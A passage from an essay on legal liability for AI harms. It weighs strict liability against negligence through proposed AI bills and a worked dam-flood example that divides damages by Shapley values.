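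A companion bill, the Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), would treat frontier models as products and allow joint and several liability across the whole chain of companies that supply and use them. In Congress, the SAFE AI Act, still only a discussion draft, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026).

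An Illinois bill, SB 3444, takes the opposite approach. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) reports that it would protect developers from lawsuits over harms of a similar size if they had not acted intentionally or recklessly and had published safety reports. A developer that was careless but not reckless could then avoid paying, leaving victims with the loss unless they could recover it from someone else.

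The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) argues that victims can't prove negligence when the evidence is inside the developer's laboratory, and that developers use contracts to shift liability to smaller companies that can't test or repair the model. LawAI, a think tank on law and AI, argues that a company that doesn't pay for the risks it imposes on others will take too many of them, and that a negligence rule leaves it free to ignore whatever risk remains after reasonable care.

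Htin argues against strict liability for rare, unforeseeable harms because it discourages innovation and could stifle open-source development. The model bill partly addresses the open-source concern by making a developer that releases a model's weights liable only for reasonably foreseeable harm, and only for five years. But the developer can't withdraw a model that others have already copied, so five years of liability for other people's misuse could still be enough to prevent a release. Htin also thinks negligence suits systems that change after release, because it can require developers to keep monitoring them.

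Another objection is that other parties may become less careful. Suppose a limit on the gates would cost the engineering firm $5 million, and there is a 10% chance that the other two failures will coincide. The limit is worth fitting because it would save $70 million in a flood, or $7 million on average. If the developer pays for everything, the firm saves nothing by fitting it. A fair division doesn't fix this either. If the firm expects to pay its Shapley value of $30 million in a flood, it would pay an average of only $3 million, which is less than the limit costs, so it still leaves the limit out.

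The problem of the $220 million recurs here. Each party has the right incentive only if it faces the full loss it could have prevented, and no division of $100 million can achieve that for all three. Strict liability makes the developer face its full loss, since its software fault was necessary for all the damage. For the other two, a regulator could require the limit and fine any firm that omits it, without waiting for a flood, much as the SEC penalized Knight for weak controls and not for the loss itself.

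I think the case for strict liability is strongest where the developer controls most of the risk and victims can't see inside the system.

 It is weaker where a cheap precaution by the operator would have prevented most of the harm.

### What surrounding conditions can bear

The flood also needed heavy rain. If the rain is counted as a fourth factor, necessary for all the damage, its Shapley value is 32.5, and the software fault's falls from 50 to 32.5. The operator's share drops to about 14 and the missing limit's to about 21. No one would pay the rain's share, so the farmers would lose almost a third of their compensation. Counting the shape of the valley or the decision to farm there as well would reduce what the companies owe even further.

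Courts assign shares of damages only to people and organizations, not to natural conditions such as rain. This is more than a convenience, because a dam's builders and operators are supposed to prepare for heavy rain. Under Kaiserman's theory, by contrast, the victim in his drunk-driving example bears the rainstorm's 18% share. That division may describe the causes of the crash fairly, but it makes the victim bear a loss for weather they didn't choose, even though the driver chose to drink.

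A court can properly reduce damages when conditions such as weather would have caused some of the loss anyway. If the storm would have flooded the lowest fields and cost the farmers $15 million even with perfect software, the companies caused only the other $85 million. This is a but-for finding about the size of the loss, so the court doesn't have to assign the storm a percentage of the responsibility.

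The conditions that contribute to a disaster can include other people's conduct. Suppose a government inspector approved the gates without a limit, and the law protects the government from being sued. A jury might put 20% of the fault on the inspector. According to Nguyen and colleagues, Utah spreads immune parties' shares of fault among the remaining parties if those shares total less than 40%. Above that level, the victim may have to bear them.

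Conditions can count for much more in explaining a disaster than in deciding who pays for it. A historian could reasonably attribute most of the violence in Myanmar to the army and to hostility that existed before Facebook. But if a court ever found that Facebook's conduct had caused some of the deaths, it would make no sense to reduce the survivors' compensation because other people already hated them.
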